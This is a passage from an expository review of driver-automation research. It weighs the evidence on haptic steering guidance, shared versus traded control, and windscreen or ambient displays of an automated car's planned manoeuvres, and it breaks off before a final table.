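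When Suryana analysed the two modes separately, the link between conflict and "AV understood me" appeared under traded control (β = −0.44) but was close to zero under shared control (β = −0.04). Drivers may have expected resistance from a car designed to steer with them, and taken it as a sign of misunderstanding only when the car was supposed to hand over control. Under shared control, more conflict was associated with a stronger feeling of sufficient control (β = 0.39, p = 0.01). Some drivers may have felt in control because they could push against the automation and get their way.

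These separate analyses are weak evidence. George and colleagues compared nine measurements with seven ratings, giving 63 slopes for each mode, and did not correct for the number of tests. By chance alone, about three of the 63 would be significant at the 5 per cent level, and under shared control three were. The researchers accepted the risk of false positives because they wanted leads for future experiments.

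### Felt control and actual control

The researchers had expected drivers who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with higher ratings for "sufficient control" (β = 0.24, p = 0.014). This result would not be statistically significant after correcting for 15 hypotheses, and the rating covers a whole drive while the reaction time comes from a single event. It is still worth explaining, because a driver who reacts late has less time to avoid the motorcyclist and so has less control in practice.

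One possible explanation is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and respond late. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control brought both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. However, their model adjusts for the control mode, so the slope compares drives within the same mode. Complacent drivers could have reacted late in each mode even if shared control made everyone faster and more confident.

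George and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the size of the correction. A driver who reacts early needs only a small movement of the wheel, which may hardly feel like an action, while one who reacts late has to steer hard and sees the car respond. Psychologists have found that people tend to perceive the effects of their own actions as weaker than they are, which might make a small, early correction feel even less like an action. The experiment did not test this explanation.

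Whatever the cause, the result shows why drivers' ratings cannot establish whether they have meaningful control. The earlier write-up was titled *The Illusion of Control?*, after the belief that one has more influence over events than one actually does. *Automation's Not Perfect But Neither Are We* (2023), which reports an online study with 99 people and a short experiment with 21, suggests that this illusion can occur in automated driving. George and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, noting that drivers may report feeling in control even when they have little ability or authority to change what happens.

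Suppose a screen shows an intent message half a second before each lane change. Drivers might say that they feel better informed and more in control, even though they don't have time to check the mirror and refuse. The display would therefore seem successful in an experiment that collected only ratings. Also recording how often drivers stopped a bad manoeuvre, and how often they wrongly stopped a good one, could reveal the problem.

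### What the drivers wrote

The open answers contain most of the study's evidence about intent. Drivers often mentioned timing. Two wrote that the car was hard to understand when it manoeuvred too early or too late. Another felt misunderstood when the car returned to its lane too soon and nearly caused a crash, a failure the researchers had designed. Two others felt understood when the car seemed to anticipate what they wanted, for instance by overtaking when they would have done so themselves.

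Drivers also objected to steering forces that opposed their intentions. Two felt, in both modes, that these forces took control away rather than sharing it. Another wrote that strong resistance made the car seem not to understand them. Under shared control, one driver felt pushed into certain moves and therefore less responsible. Under traded control, drivers often complained about the handover. Four mentioned the effort of readjusting after an abrupt takeover, though one liked that the automation gave up control as soon as they intervened.

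Two drivers described subtle torque on the wheel as a helpful sign of what the car was about to do. Another found the torque too strong, and one of the drivers who liked how little pressure it took to override the car also complained of unnecessary jerks in the steering. These answers are the study's most direct support for using the steering wheel to signal the car's intent, and they suggest that the strength of the signal matters as much as its presence.

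Two drivers instead said they understood the car because they had learned during the experiment how each mode worked. Practice may therefore partly replace an intent message, at least when the automation behaves much the same on every drive. It would help less with a car that times its own lane changes in unfamiliar traffic.

Some answers concerned attention and responsibility rather than intent. One driver said the need for constant vigilance reduced their sense of control. Another felt less responsible under traded control because they could leave the steering to the car. A driver who had never used such a system before felt more responsible because they had little trust in it. That answer fits Suryana's proposition that operators feel responsible only while they perceive a hazard.

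The names of these themes depend partly on the two researchers who sorted the answers. They checked 57 possible factors and agreed on 38. Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.54. Cohen's kappa, which also adjusts for chance, was slightly negative, but it can mislead when the coders never agree that a factor is absent, as happened here. The researchers then discussed their differences and settled on 47 factors.

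In the earlier write-up, the coders checked 53 factors and reached an agreement score (AC1) of 0.75. The final themes are reasonable summaries of what drivers experienced, but other coders might have separated, for example, "mismatched timing" from "mismatched anticipation of intention" differently. The number of drivers mentioned under a theme is also not a measure of how common it was, because the questions asked for examples and many drivers may have left out things they had noticed.

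### Three guidelines and the evidence for them

George and colleagues reduce their results to three guidelines for partly automated cars:

1. Make it effortless for the driver to intervene.
2. Communicate the automation's intent transparently, through touch, sight and sound.
3. Allocate authority clearly, so that the driver stays appropriately engaged.

The guideline on intervention has the broadest support. Drivers praised easy overrides and complained of resistance. In the mode that required less peak torque, they also reacted faster and rated their control higher. The exploratory link between conflict and drivers' sense of control under shared control slightly complicates this, since some resistance may help drivers notice that they are steering.

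The evidence on clear authority comes mainly from the drivers' open answers. Drivers described their role as supervising the car under traded control and as driving or correcting it under shared control. Some felt less responsible when the car forced them into a move or handled the situation without them. Ratings of responsibility did not differ detectably between the modes.

The experiment supports communicating intent only indirectly, because it did not compare a group of drivers who received an intent message with a group who did not. The car did not display its planned path or announce its manoeuvres by voice, so the experiment provides no evidence about the visual and auditory messages that the guideline recommends. The steering wheel did convey information about the automation's plan, but the researchers did not vary that information independently of how much authority the driver had.

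The guideline instead depends on inference. Drivers disliked being surprised or opposed by the car, and more conflict was associated with a weaker feeling of being understood. The guideline assumes that drivers would have been less surprised and opposed the car less if it had shown its plan earlier, which is plausible but untested. A clear message could even increase conflict. A driver who sees from an arrow that the car is about to move towards a motorcyclist will probably resist sooner and harder, which would be a success despite the increase in measured conflict.

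Makers can also reduce mismatched intentions by changing how the car drives, not just by improving its messages. If drivers complain that the car returns to its lane too early, the maker can make it return later. George and colleagues also recommend paths that match the driver's preferences. Such changes would prevent some mismatches, but not silent failures.

Suryana's earlier write-up of the same experiment listed four lessons: training drivers, making interventions easy and smooth, attending to the quality of individual interactions, and designing interfaces that sustain a sense of accountability. It mentioned that drivers need transparency, but did not make communicating intent a separate lesson. Researchers with largely the same results could therefore reasonably leave that guideline out. The experiment makes the guideline more credible, but it is better read as a hypothesis than as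 a finding.

A direct test would need only modest changes to the experiment. Researchers could keep the road, the motorcyclist and the steering controller the same, and show half the drivers the planned path two or three seconds before each manoeuvre. They could then compare how many drivers in each group steered away in time, how many cancelled a safe manoeuvre, and how well they could say what the car had been about to do. They would also need to include some drives without a failure, so that drivers could not assume every drive contained one.

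### Who took part and what the simulation left out

All 24 drivers came from the student and research community at Delft, were between 23 and 36 years old and had held a licence for at least a year. Many had little experience with automated vehicles. Older drivers may need longer to respond, and experienced owners may have learned to predict their cars or to ignore them. George and colleagues say the sample limits how far the results apply to other people, but argue that their main contribution is a method for evaluating control, which a larger study could reuse.

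Nobody could be hurt in the simulator, which may have made the drivers bolder and the car seem safer than it would on a road. The simulator also did not move, so drivers could not feel the car accelerate or turn. On a real road, drivers sense sideways movement with their bodies as well as their eyes and hands, which might reduce the advantage of feeling the automation's plan through the wheel. Because the speed was fixed, drivers who were unsure what the car was about to do could not brake first and work it out afterwards, as they often can on a real road.

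In the failure that mattered most, the driver was always right to disagree with the automation, so letting the driver override it was always safe. On the road, however, the automation may detect a car in the blind spot that the driver has missed, and an effortless override would let the driver steer into it. George and colleagues call such situations important to study in future experiments, because authority may have to shift differently when the automation has better information than the driver.

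## Experiments on steering forces as a signal

In the Delft experiment, the same torque steered the car and let drivers feel where it was heading. Designers of steering guidance can partly separate these two effects, because they choose the path the system aims for, how hard it pulls towards that path and how much force the driver needs to overrule it.

### How a torque conveys a plan

In its simplest form, the automation's torque is proportional to the gap between the steering angle it has computed and the actual angle of the steering wheel:

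T = K × (θ_plan − θ_wheel)

Here T is the torque in newton metres, the angles are in radians, and K is the stiffness of the guidance in newton metres per radian (Nm/rad). If the driver holds the wheel straight when the plan requires a left turn, the wheel pulls to the left, and the pull grows with the gap between the actual and planned angles. If the driver lets the wheel turn, the gap closes and the pull fades, so drivers feel the plan most clearly when they resist it.

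How strong the pull is depends on the manoeuvre. Huijsing (2022), in *Haptic steering support*, a master's thesis from Delft, modelled a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering ratio of 16 to 1. In such a car, the five-second motorway lane change described earlier turns the steering wheel by only about 3 degrees, if we ignore tyre slip. A sharper swerve might take 10 degrees. With illustrative values for K, a driver who holds the wheel straight feels these torques:

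| Planned steering angle | Soft guidance (4 Nm/rad) | Stiff guidance (20 Nm/rad) |
|---|---|---|
| 3° (lane change) | 0.2 Nm | 1.0 Nm |
| 10° (swerve) | 0.7 Nm | 3.5 Nm |

With soft guidance, an ordinary lane change at motorway speed produces a pull on the steering wheel barely above the 0.2 Nm that George and colleagues ignored as noise. A driver could easily mistake it for the effect of a slope in the road surface.

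Working systems often calculate the torque from the car's position and direction. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) gives this formula for guidance towards the centre of the lane:

T = K₁ × (a₁e_y + a₂ė_y + a₃e_θ + a₄ė_θ)

Here e_y is the car's sideways error at a point just ahead, and e_θ is its directional error at a point further away. A dot marks an error's rate of change, the a values are weights, and K₁ sets the overall strength. Because the formula includes rates of change, the driver feels a stronger pull when the car is leaving the path quickly, even if it has not yet gone far.

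### Four design choices

van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2017), in *Four design choices for haptic shared control*, proposed the architecture that George and colleagues later used for both of their control modes. Designers adjust four things separately:

- The reference path is the line that the system aims for, preferably one that a human driver might take.
- The level of support is how much of the steering for an upcoming bend the system supplies in advance, whether or not the car has strayed.
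- The strength of feedback is how hard the system corrects the car once it has strayed from the reference path.
- The level of authority is how stiff the wheel is around the system's preferred angle, and so how much force the driver needs to turn it elsewhere.

The reference path gives the driver information about where the car is going, because it determines which way the wheel pulls. A higher level of authority gives the system more power over the wheel by making it stiffer. This makes the pull easier to feel but adds no information about where the car is going. Support and feedback torques both push the wheel and show the driver something about the plan. *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts* (Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues, 2018) compares feedback to a teacher who corrects every small deviation, and support to one who shows the way. Support is closer to an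 intent message because the car doesn't have to go wrong first, but it also does part of the steering for the driver.

### When the reference path is not the driver's own

Many drivers cut the inside of a bend, and a system that aims for the middle of the lane pushes them back out. Scholtens and colleagues report that drivers in a 2014 study by Rolf Boink, David Abbink and others at Delft applied more torque with guidance than without it. Scholtens and colleagues attribute the increase to misaligned intentions. Boink's team had also explored reducing conflict by fitting the reference path to the driver.

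Huijsing used a mathematical model of a driver to simulate conflicts between the driver's steering and the guidance. When both followed the same path, their torques opposed each other 0.6 per cent of the time. When the simulated driver cut the bend sharply and the guidance cut it only moderately, this rose to 5.7 per cent, and the average conflict torque rose from 0.012 to 0.076 Nm. The simulated driver could not adapt to the guidance or give in to it, as real drivers may.

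Scholtens and colleagues tested 16 people aged 23 to 28 in a simulator at a fixed 86 km/h. The drivers first took a series of bends without help, and the researchers fitted a reference path to their average line. In a second session, the drivers tried a new controller that followed this path and supplied steering in advance, an older controller that aimed for the centre of the lane, and no guidance. Conflicts were 2.3 times as frequent with the older controller as with the new one, and drivers applied 3.2 times as much torque. Their ratings of usefulness and satisfaction did not differ significantly.

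The new controller differed from the old one in both its path and its advance support, so the experiment does not fully separate their effects. Scholtens and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the advance support, because the corrective torques of the two controllers were similar in size.

Drivers had fewer conflicts with the system in left-hand bends than in right-hand ones, even though the reference path matched their average line less closely there (to within about 17 centimetres, compared with 4 in right-hand bends). In the left-hand bends, the path happened to start slightly towards the inside, the direction in which drivers tend to cut. The researchers conclude that drivers experience less conflict as long as the system supports the direction they first want to go, though they arrived at this explanation after seeing the data. If it also holds for lane changes, makers should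 worry more about when and in which direction the wheel first pulls than about copying each driver's exact line.

According to Huijsing, earlier studies found that fully personalised paths did not significantly improve drivers' acceptance, so she gave everyone the same path with moderate corner-cutting. Her experiment varied the level of support in six steps, from none to all the steering that the reference path required. Huijsing, Pool and colleagues published the results in *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (2026). Total conflict was 70 per cent lower at the highest level of support than at the lowest, and drivers' steering effort was 81 per cent lower than in manual driving. Drivers also rated the guidance higher as support increased. Most of the remaining conflict arose as drivers entered and left the bends.

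This result is less reassuring for a supervising driver than it looks, because low conflict can mean either that drivers agreed with the system's plan or that they had stopped steering. Drivers were happiest when the system did nearly all the steering. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) reports that distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow guidance of fixed strength. These drivers might follow a bad path with just as little conflict.

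### A clearer signal is harder to override

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, observe that design guidelines commonly call for people to have continuous communication with the automation and to keep final authority over it. When torque is proportional to the gap, these two aims compete. Suppose a driver notices any pull above 0.2 Nm and can comfortably resist up to 3 Nm:

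| Guidance | Smallest gap the driver notices | Largest gap the driver can comfortably resist |
|---|---|---|
| Soft (4 Nm/rad) | 2.9° | 43° |
| Stiff (20 Nm/rad) | 0.6° | 8.6° |

When the guidance is five times as stiff, the driver can feel planned steering changes one-fifth the size, but the range of changes the driver can comfortably refuse also shrinks to one-fifth, so no value of the stiffness K improves both. In Huijsing's simulation, doubling the stiffness of the wheel more than tripled the average conflict torque, from 0.013 to 0.043 Nm, even though the driver and the guidance aimed for the same path. The size of this increase is uncertain because the model did not let the driver's muscles adapt to a stiffer wheel.

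Capping the torque could keep stiff guidance from becoming too hard to resist. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a system that limited guidance to 5 Nm, so that the driver could overrule it at any time by applying more. With stiff guidance and a much lower cap, say 1.5 Nm, the driver would still notice a gap of less than one degree. But the pull would stop growing at a gap of about 4 degrees, so the driver could not feel the difference between a brisk lane change and a violent swerve. The guidance would also be less able to keep a distracted driver in the lane.

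Authority can also vary with the situation. *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority* describes a simulator study with 14 drivers in which the wheel became stiffer as the car had less time left before crossing the lane line. This gave similar safety margins to a wheel that was always stiff, with less conflict torque. The study concerned lane keeping, and a driver who deliberately crossed the line to avoid debris might meet the most resistance just when they needed to steer.

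Other designs adjust the strength of the guidance to the driver. In the 2021 study of distracted drivers, the guidance adapted to the measured electrical activity of the driver's forearm muscles. Both attentive and distracted drivers had a lower workload and less risk of leaving the lane than with fixed guidance or none. In *Haptic guidance on demand*, Smisek, Mugge and colleagues let eight operators set the strength of the guidance by how hard they gripped, and suggested that this could serve as an override when the system malfunctions. In a car, the software would have to distinguish a deliberate squeeze from one caused by surprise.

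Nishimura, Wada and Sugiyama (2015), in *Haptic Shared Control in Steering Operation Based on Cooperative Status*, studied lane changes started by the driver. Their method multiplies the driver's torque and the system's torque separately by the car's sideways speed. If the car is moving left while the driver pushes left and the system pushes right, the driver's product is positive and the system's is negative, which shows that the system is resisting the driver. The system can then switch to following the new lane. Drivers changed lanes smoothly without a significant change in their torque, and lane keeping improved. A carmaker might use the same calculation to detect when a driver is resisting a lane change started by the system, and cancel the manoeuvre.

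For silent failures, adapting to the driver seems safer than adapting to what the software detects on the road. A system that has missed a motorcycle may calculate that the car has plenty of room while the driver is already resisting the steering.

### Announcing a lane change through the wheel

A brief cue before the manoeuvre would avoid the need for a strong, continuous pull. The wheel could give a short push to the left two seconds before a lane change to the left. However, a push also steers the car a little unless an equal push in the other direction follows. Vibration has almost no effect on the car's path because it alternates between directions, but for the same reason it does not show which way the car will go. Vibrating only one side of the rim might show the direction.

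The experiments on bends, lane keeping and driver-initiated lane changes do not show whether drivers would understand such cues. Drivers might confuse them with lane departure warnings, which in many cars also vibrate the wheel. Vasquez, Negroni and colleagues (2026), in *ELI*, note that researchers have used force-feedback steering wheels to signal disagreement between the driver and the automation. That signal requires the driver to have steered already, whereas an announcement has to arrive before the driver or the car acts. The two Delft drivers who found subtle torque helpful were describing a continuous pull, so their comments only indirectly support a separate cue.

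### Cars that let the driver steer along

Some cars on sale already share the steering with the driver. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, calls lane centring "cooperative steering" if it stays on while the driver steers within the lane. The driver can then feel corrections that are too small to see. According to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist worked this way. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped centring the car when the driver steered. Tesla drivers then had to switch the system back on, while Super Cruise could resume by itself once the driver returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering.

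Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of these four makes. The owners watched videos of a car like theirs on an empty motorway, overtaking a pickup and trailer that hugged the lane line, and overtaking a pickup and trailer that had been weaving. They then said what they would do. The table compares owners of cooperative systems with the others, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

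| Situation | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% more likely (3 to 77) | No clear difference |
| Trailer on the line | 26% more likely (8 to 45) | 40% less likely (9 to 61) |
| Weaving trailer | 29% more likely (12 to 46) | 48% less likely (22 to 67) |

The effect on hands is smaller than the relative figures suggest. For the weaving trailer, 9 per cent of Tesla owners and 11 per cent of GM owners said they would have no hands on the wheel, against 7 per cent of Ford owners and 3 per cent of Nissan owners, so most people in every group said they would hold it. The survey also recorded intentions, not behaviour, and people who buy a Ford or a Nissan may differ from Tesla and GM buyers in ways the researchers did not measure.

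Most owners in all four groups believed that their system stayed on when they steered, so knowledge of the design can hardly explain the difference. IIHS suggests instead that drivers may avoid steering if they have to reactivate the system every time. Its *automation safeguards test and rating protocol* recommends that lane centring stay on when drivers adjust the wheel and encourage them to share the steering.

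The survey did not test whether owners of cooperative systems could predict the car's next move any better. It also did not cover how hard the wheel pushes back, although Mueller and colleagues report complaints that some systems "fight" the driver. Some makers let the resistance start high and fall quickly as the driver keeps turning. The driver can then feel that the system is steering differently, but doesn't have to push hard against it for long. The best way to tune this resistance remains unclear.

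Many owners would not always feel these forces, because about three-quarters of the whole sample drove hands-free at least sometimes. Only 13 to 18 per cent in each group preferred to be involved in the steering.

### What a torque cannot convey

At any moment, a torque on the steering wheel has only a direction and a strength. A gentle pull to the left could be the start of a lane change, a correction within the lane or a response to a misread road marking, and all three may feel the same to the driver in the first half-second. The driver cannot tell from the force why the software chose the manoeuvre, which gap in the traffic the car is heading for or whether it will brake on the way.

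A continuous pull on the steering wheel also cannot signal a manoeuvre far in advance. The older controller in the experiment by Scholtens and colleagues used a look-ahead time of 0.7 seconds, or about 17 metres at the speed they used. If a system instead pulled the wheel towards the angle it would need in three seconds' time, the car would start to turn three seconds early. A pulse could signal the later manoeuvre without turning the car early, but drivers would have to learn what it meant.

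When an automated car plans to continue straight, the driver may feel no force on the steering wheel. If the car has failed to detect a trailer in its lane, as in the Jiangxi crash, a driver holding the wheel feels the same lack of force as on an empty road. A screen could show the planned path in such cases, and the steering torque could then stay light enough for the driver to override.

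## Experiments on displays of the planned manoeuvre

A display that draws the car's planned path as a line can show that the car is about to drive straight on towards a trailer it has failed to detect, which the steering wheel cannot show. Researchers have tested such lines, as well as strips of coloured light and symbols for the system's uncertainty. Most experiments examined whether people trusted the car. Fewer examined whether people understood its next move, kept looking at the road or stopped it from making a mistake. A display can improve one of these outcomes and leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

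### What each design shows

With an instrument screen, the driver has to compare a small picture of the road with the road itself. If the software has failed to detect a trailer, the picture shows an empty lane, and the driver has to notice that the trailer is missing from it.

Projection on the windscreen makes the comparison easier. Augmented reality places computer graphics over the driver's view, so the path appears to lie on the road and would visibly run into the real trailer. But the displays in current cars are small. In *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022) give the virtual screen of one Volkswagen unit as 217 by 88 millimetres. Their own experiment used a simulated display that covered the whole windscreen.

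How far ahead the line reaches also matters. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) used software that predicted other vehicles' movements over the next three seconds. At 100 km/h, a line showing three seconds of the car's own path would be 83 metres long. At the start of the five-second lane change described earlier, the line would end 2.4 metres to the side, well into the next lane.

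To give a driver time to stop for a stationary trailer, the line would have to cover at least 4.5 seconds of travel. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond covers 69 metres before braking and another 55 metres while stopping at a deceleration of 7 m/s². When an 83-metre line first touches the trailer, the car is already too close to stop.

Ambient light displays are strips of lights inside the car that a driver can notice without looking straight at them. Löcken, Heuten and Boll (2016), in *AutoAmbiCar*, built one to show an automated car's short-term plans, partly because people are bad at watching a system for long periods. They called their first results promising but said the idea needed more research. A strip could light up on the left before the car changes lanes to the left, but it could not show the exact path or the gap the car is heading for.

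### From uncertainty symbols to coloured paths

Two experiments from 2013 displayed the system's uncertainty rather than its planned manoeuvre. As Colley and colleagues recount in their 2023 paper, Johannes Beller and colleagues showed drivers a simple human-like symbol when the automation reached its limits. Drivers then took over with more time left before a collision, and their situation awareness and trust were higher. Tove Helldin and colleagues used bars to show how certain the system was. Their drivers also took over sooner, but they trusted the automation less. A trust rating is therefore a poor guide to whether a display helps drivers intervene.

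A symbol or a row of bars does not show what the software is uncertain about. Alexander Kunze and colleagues used augmented reality to show uncertainty in the car's steering and speed control, and found that hue conveyed urgency especially well. They later argued against showing uncertainty on the instrument screen, because this could increase drivers' workload, and used a light strip and a vibrating seat instead.

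Colley's group applied the idea of colour to the planned path. In their 2023 paper, the line is blue near the car, where the plan is most certain, and turns red further ahead. Others have continued with ambient light, including Figalová, Chuang and colleagues in the Level 3 experiment reported in *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers’ Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload*.

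### Does showing the path raise trust?

For their 2022 experiment, Colley and colleagues recruited 241 people in the United States and excluded 25 who failed attention checks, which left 216. Each watched a video of a drive through a busy city centre and imagined sitting in a highly automated car. Graphics simulated a windscreen display with up to three layers:

- Detection: colours marked the pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and signs that the software had recognised.
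- Prediction: circles above pedestrians showed whether they were likely to cross, and arrows showed where other vehicles would go.
- Planning: arrows on the road showed the car's own path.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eight combinations of graphics, from none to all three layers. People who saw the car's own path trusted the car less, with an average rating of 3.11 on a five-point scale, against 3.54 for those who did not see the path, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations (p = 0.001). The prediction layer raised mental workload from 9.89 to 12.40 on a 20-point scale, about half a standard deviation.

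Colley and colleagues (2023) found the opposite effect on trust. In their second experiment, 238 people watched footage of a real drive, with or without the car's planned path displayed and with or without the predicted paths of other vehicles. Displaying the planned path raised trust, and displaying the predicted paths raised perceived safety.

Several differences could explain the contradiction. In 2022 the researchers drew the vehicles' paths by hand, and the graphics for detected objects flickered and contained errors. In 2023 a person drove the car during the recording, and real planning software computed the path afterwards. The streets and the style of the graphics also differed.

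Readers of later summaries can miss this disagreement. Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* that showing the planned path increased trust in the 2022 experiment, but the figures in the 2022 paper show a decrease.

Smaller experiments mostly favour displays. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) tested four designs in virtual reality with 20 people. The designs used augmented reality, a head-up display or bands of light. All four raised trust compared with no display. They hardly differed from each other, but a study with so few people could have detected only large differences. *AR4CAD* (Müller, Colley and colleagues, 2022), a simulator study with 18 people, found that trust depended strongly on showing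 the car's driving decisions and other road users.

Two groups have tested such displays on real roads. Gwangbin Kim and colleagues, in *What and When to Explain?* (2023), evaluated explanations in highly automated vehicles, and Lukas Flohr and colleagues tested a windscreen display that marked detected objects. According to the 2026 paper by Colley and colleagues, both confirmed that showing what the car has detected and where it plans to go helps maintain appropriate trust and makes the system more useful. These findings are more credible than ratings of a video because they come from real traffic, but the cars were again meant to need no supervision.

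### Tuning the display to each person's ratings

The 2026 study tested whether software could find a better display than a designer could. The participants, 74 people in the United States, rode on three days in a simulated Level 4 car, which needs no supervision. After watching each short drive, they rated the display. The software then used Bayesian optimisation to estimate how the ratings depended on 16 settings, such as the size and transparency of the planned path, and to pick the next combination to try. It aimed for high ratings of trust, perceived safety and appearance, among other things, and for low mental workload.

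After the first day, the researchers continued the loop for some participants and froze the design for others. Ratings were better in the group where the loop continued. In that group, average trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 over the three days, and predictability rose from 4.1 to 4.7. Mental workload fell from 7.3 to 4.4 out of 20. Most of that fall happened by the second day, which suggests that some of the benefit came from getting used to the task.

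Colley and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only opinions and not, for example, how well people took over. Their comparisons of designs also leave out the group without a display. A more serious problem for supervised cars is that if showing the software's mistakes lowers trust, as it may have done in 2022, an optimiser set to raise trust will tend to hide them. The participants gave near-maximum ratings after no more than about 20 minutes of simulated riding, which is far too little to learn how often a car makes mistakes.

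### Understanding the next move

In the 2022 experiment, participants rated the statement that it was always clear what the car would do next. This was the closest measure of whether the display conveyed intent. None of the layers, including the car's own path, made a detectable difference to the ratings. Perhaps viewers could already guess most moves from the traffic. The ratings also record only how clear the next move seemed, so researchers could instead pause the drive and ask people what the car is about to do.

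Showing the car's own path made the reasons for its behaviour seem less clear when the detection layer was off, but clearer when it was on (p = 0.023 for the interaction). An arrow curving to the left makes more sense if the display also marks the lorry that the car is avoiding. Showing both would also help a supervising driver find silent failures, because an arrow leading towards an unmarked motorcycle reveals where the car plans to go and that it has missed the motorcycle.

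In the first of two 2023 experiments, with 280 people, Colley and colleagues compared twelve ways of drawing paths in a simulated city. Participants understood the situation better with a single line than with two lines marking the car's edges, which one person said were easy to mistake for headlights. They understood it less well when the line faded with distance. No design differed detectably from having no display, but with only about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate benefits.

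Studies that measured situation awareness more broadly had better results. *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* (el Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which situation awareness increased when a bar of lights showed the car's path and the direction of conflicts with other traffic. In three studies by Wiegand, displays of events beyond the driver's view improved awareness of distant hazards at takeover requests.

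### Looking at the display or at the road

People who watch a drive on a computer see the road and the display on the same monitor, so the online experiments could not measure glances away from the road. A simple calculation shows why they matter. Suppose an instrument screen announces each lane change for three seconds, and the driver looks at it for one second at regular intervals:

| Driver looks at the screen every | Chance that a look begins during the message | Time spent looking at the screen |
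|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 60% | 20% |
| 10 seconds | 30% | 10% |
| 20 seconds | 15% | 5% |

A driver who looks down often enough to catch most messages misses a fifth of what happens on the road, and at 100 km/h the car travels 28 metres during each look. A sound or a light at the edge of the driver's vision could prompt the driver to look down only when there is a message to see. Colley and colleagues report that Kunze's light strip and vibrating seat let people pay more attention to the road.

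A windscreen projection keeps the driver's eyes forward but can still distract. In the 2022 experiment, the prediction layer raised ratings of visual clutter from 2.53 to 4.16 on a seven-point scale. A driver might also concentrate on the highlighted objects and overlook a motorcycle the software has not highlighted, though the experiment did not test this.

Detailed visual messages can be demanding even on a display with little clutter. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared three levels of detail and found higher mental workload at the middle level than with no explanation, especially when the explanations were only visual.

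Colley and colleagues suggest that the prediction layer made people compare their own expectations of other road users with the software's predictions, as a supervising driver must. The extra workload is worthwhile if it helps drivers find errors and leaves them enough attention for the road. The experiment did not test this, because participants watched a video and did not have to find errors or drive.

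### Which displays help drivers intervene

Displays that show the system's limits or what it has detected have the best evidence of helping drivers intervene. Beller's symbol and Helldin's bars both led drivers to take over earlier. Figalová and colleagues found that ambient light showing the system's reliability improved takeovers without increasing mental workload.

Dziennus (2016), in *Ambient light based interaction concept for an integrative driver assistance system*, tested a situation closer to Level 2. Drivers in a simulator moved from automation that needed no monitoring to automation they had to supervise. A strip of lights around them announced the change, and in one version it also marked the vehicles the sensors had detected. Drivers who saw these markings took over at a greater distance from the vehicle in front (p = 0.04).

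The lights may have helped because a driver who sees that a vehicle is unmarked has reason to expect that the car will not brake for it. But Dziennus concluded only that the display brought drivers back to monitoring and changed where they looked. He wrote that further work was needed to find out whether it helped them anticipate the automation's behaviour.

The Level 3 experiment by el Jouhri and colleagues tested a display that showed people what to do. Forty-five people aged 18 to 28 played a phone game while a simulated car drove itself along a foggy motorway. Four times, the car signalled for them to take over and brake. One group heard only a sound. The other two also saw the word "Brake" on a screen and ambient light, which was red for one group and blue for the other. These two groups reacted faster than the first, and the colour made no significant difference.

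This result is evidence for a clearer takeover request, not for an intent message. The car also overtook slower traffic during the drive, but the screen and lights did not announce those manoeuvres. The researchers added the screen and lights together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

None of the displays that improved takeovers showed the planned manoeuvre. Experiments with displays that did show it mainly measured trust, workload and other opinions, often among viewers who had no driving controls. The evidence so far therefore does not establish that a driver who can see the planned path is more likely to stop a bad lane change.

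### Passengers and supervisors

A passenger and a supervising driver can want the same information for different purposes. *Development and evaluation of passenger assistance system concepts to reduce passenger discomfort* (Ittner, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator study with 40 people in which passengers of human-driven cars received information such as the driver's attentiveness or the safety distance to the car in front. Several of the displays reduced discomfort. Reassuring the passengers was appropriate because the researchers had chosen situations that were safe but might feel dangerous.

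A Level 2 driver needs reassurance only when the plan is safe. When it is unsafe, a good display should make the driver uneasy enough to act. Researchers studying highly automated cars sometimes treat this readiness to act as a drawback. Colley and colleagues expect people with good situation awareness to be less inclined to take over, which they say preserves the benefits of automation, but for a driver supervising the car this is a benefit only if the car is right.

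Findings about legibility probably transfer best to Level 2 drivers. If passengers mistake two lines for headlights or find a display cluttered, drivers are likely to as well. Workload scores transfer less well, because a passenger can study the display while a driver also has to watch the road, check the mirrors and be ready to steer. Reaction times from Level 3 also transfer poorly, because they measure responses to a takeover request, which a Level 2 driver doesn't get when the system fails silently.

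Soyeon Kim's Delft dissertation, *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (2024), reports simulator tests at partial and conditional automation. Information about the automation raised trust and acceptance, and sound was especially effective for announcing manoeuvres. The gain in trust is therefore not limited to passengers. However, higher trust and acceptance do not show that drivers can stop an error.

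Ittner and colleagues also describe a study on public roads in which drivers with lane keeping assistance used a head-up display that showed what the system was doing. They reported that monitoring the system took less effort than with a commercial display. The study is closer to a Level 2 driver's situation, but less effort could mean either that checking had become easier or that drivers were checking less.

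### When the car deserves less trust

To find out whether a display calibrates trust, researchers have to vary how well the car drives as well as what the display shows. The following ratings are invented to show why:

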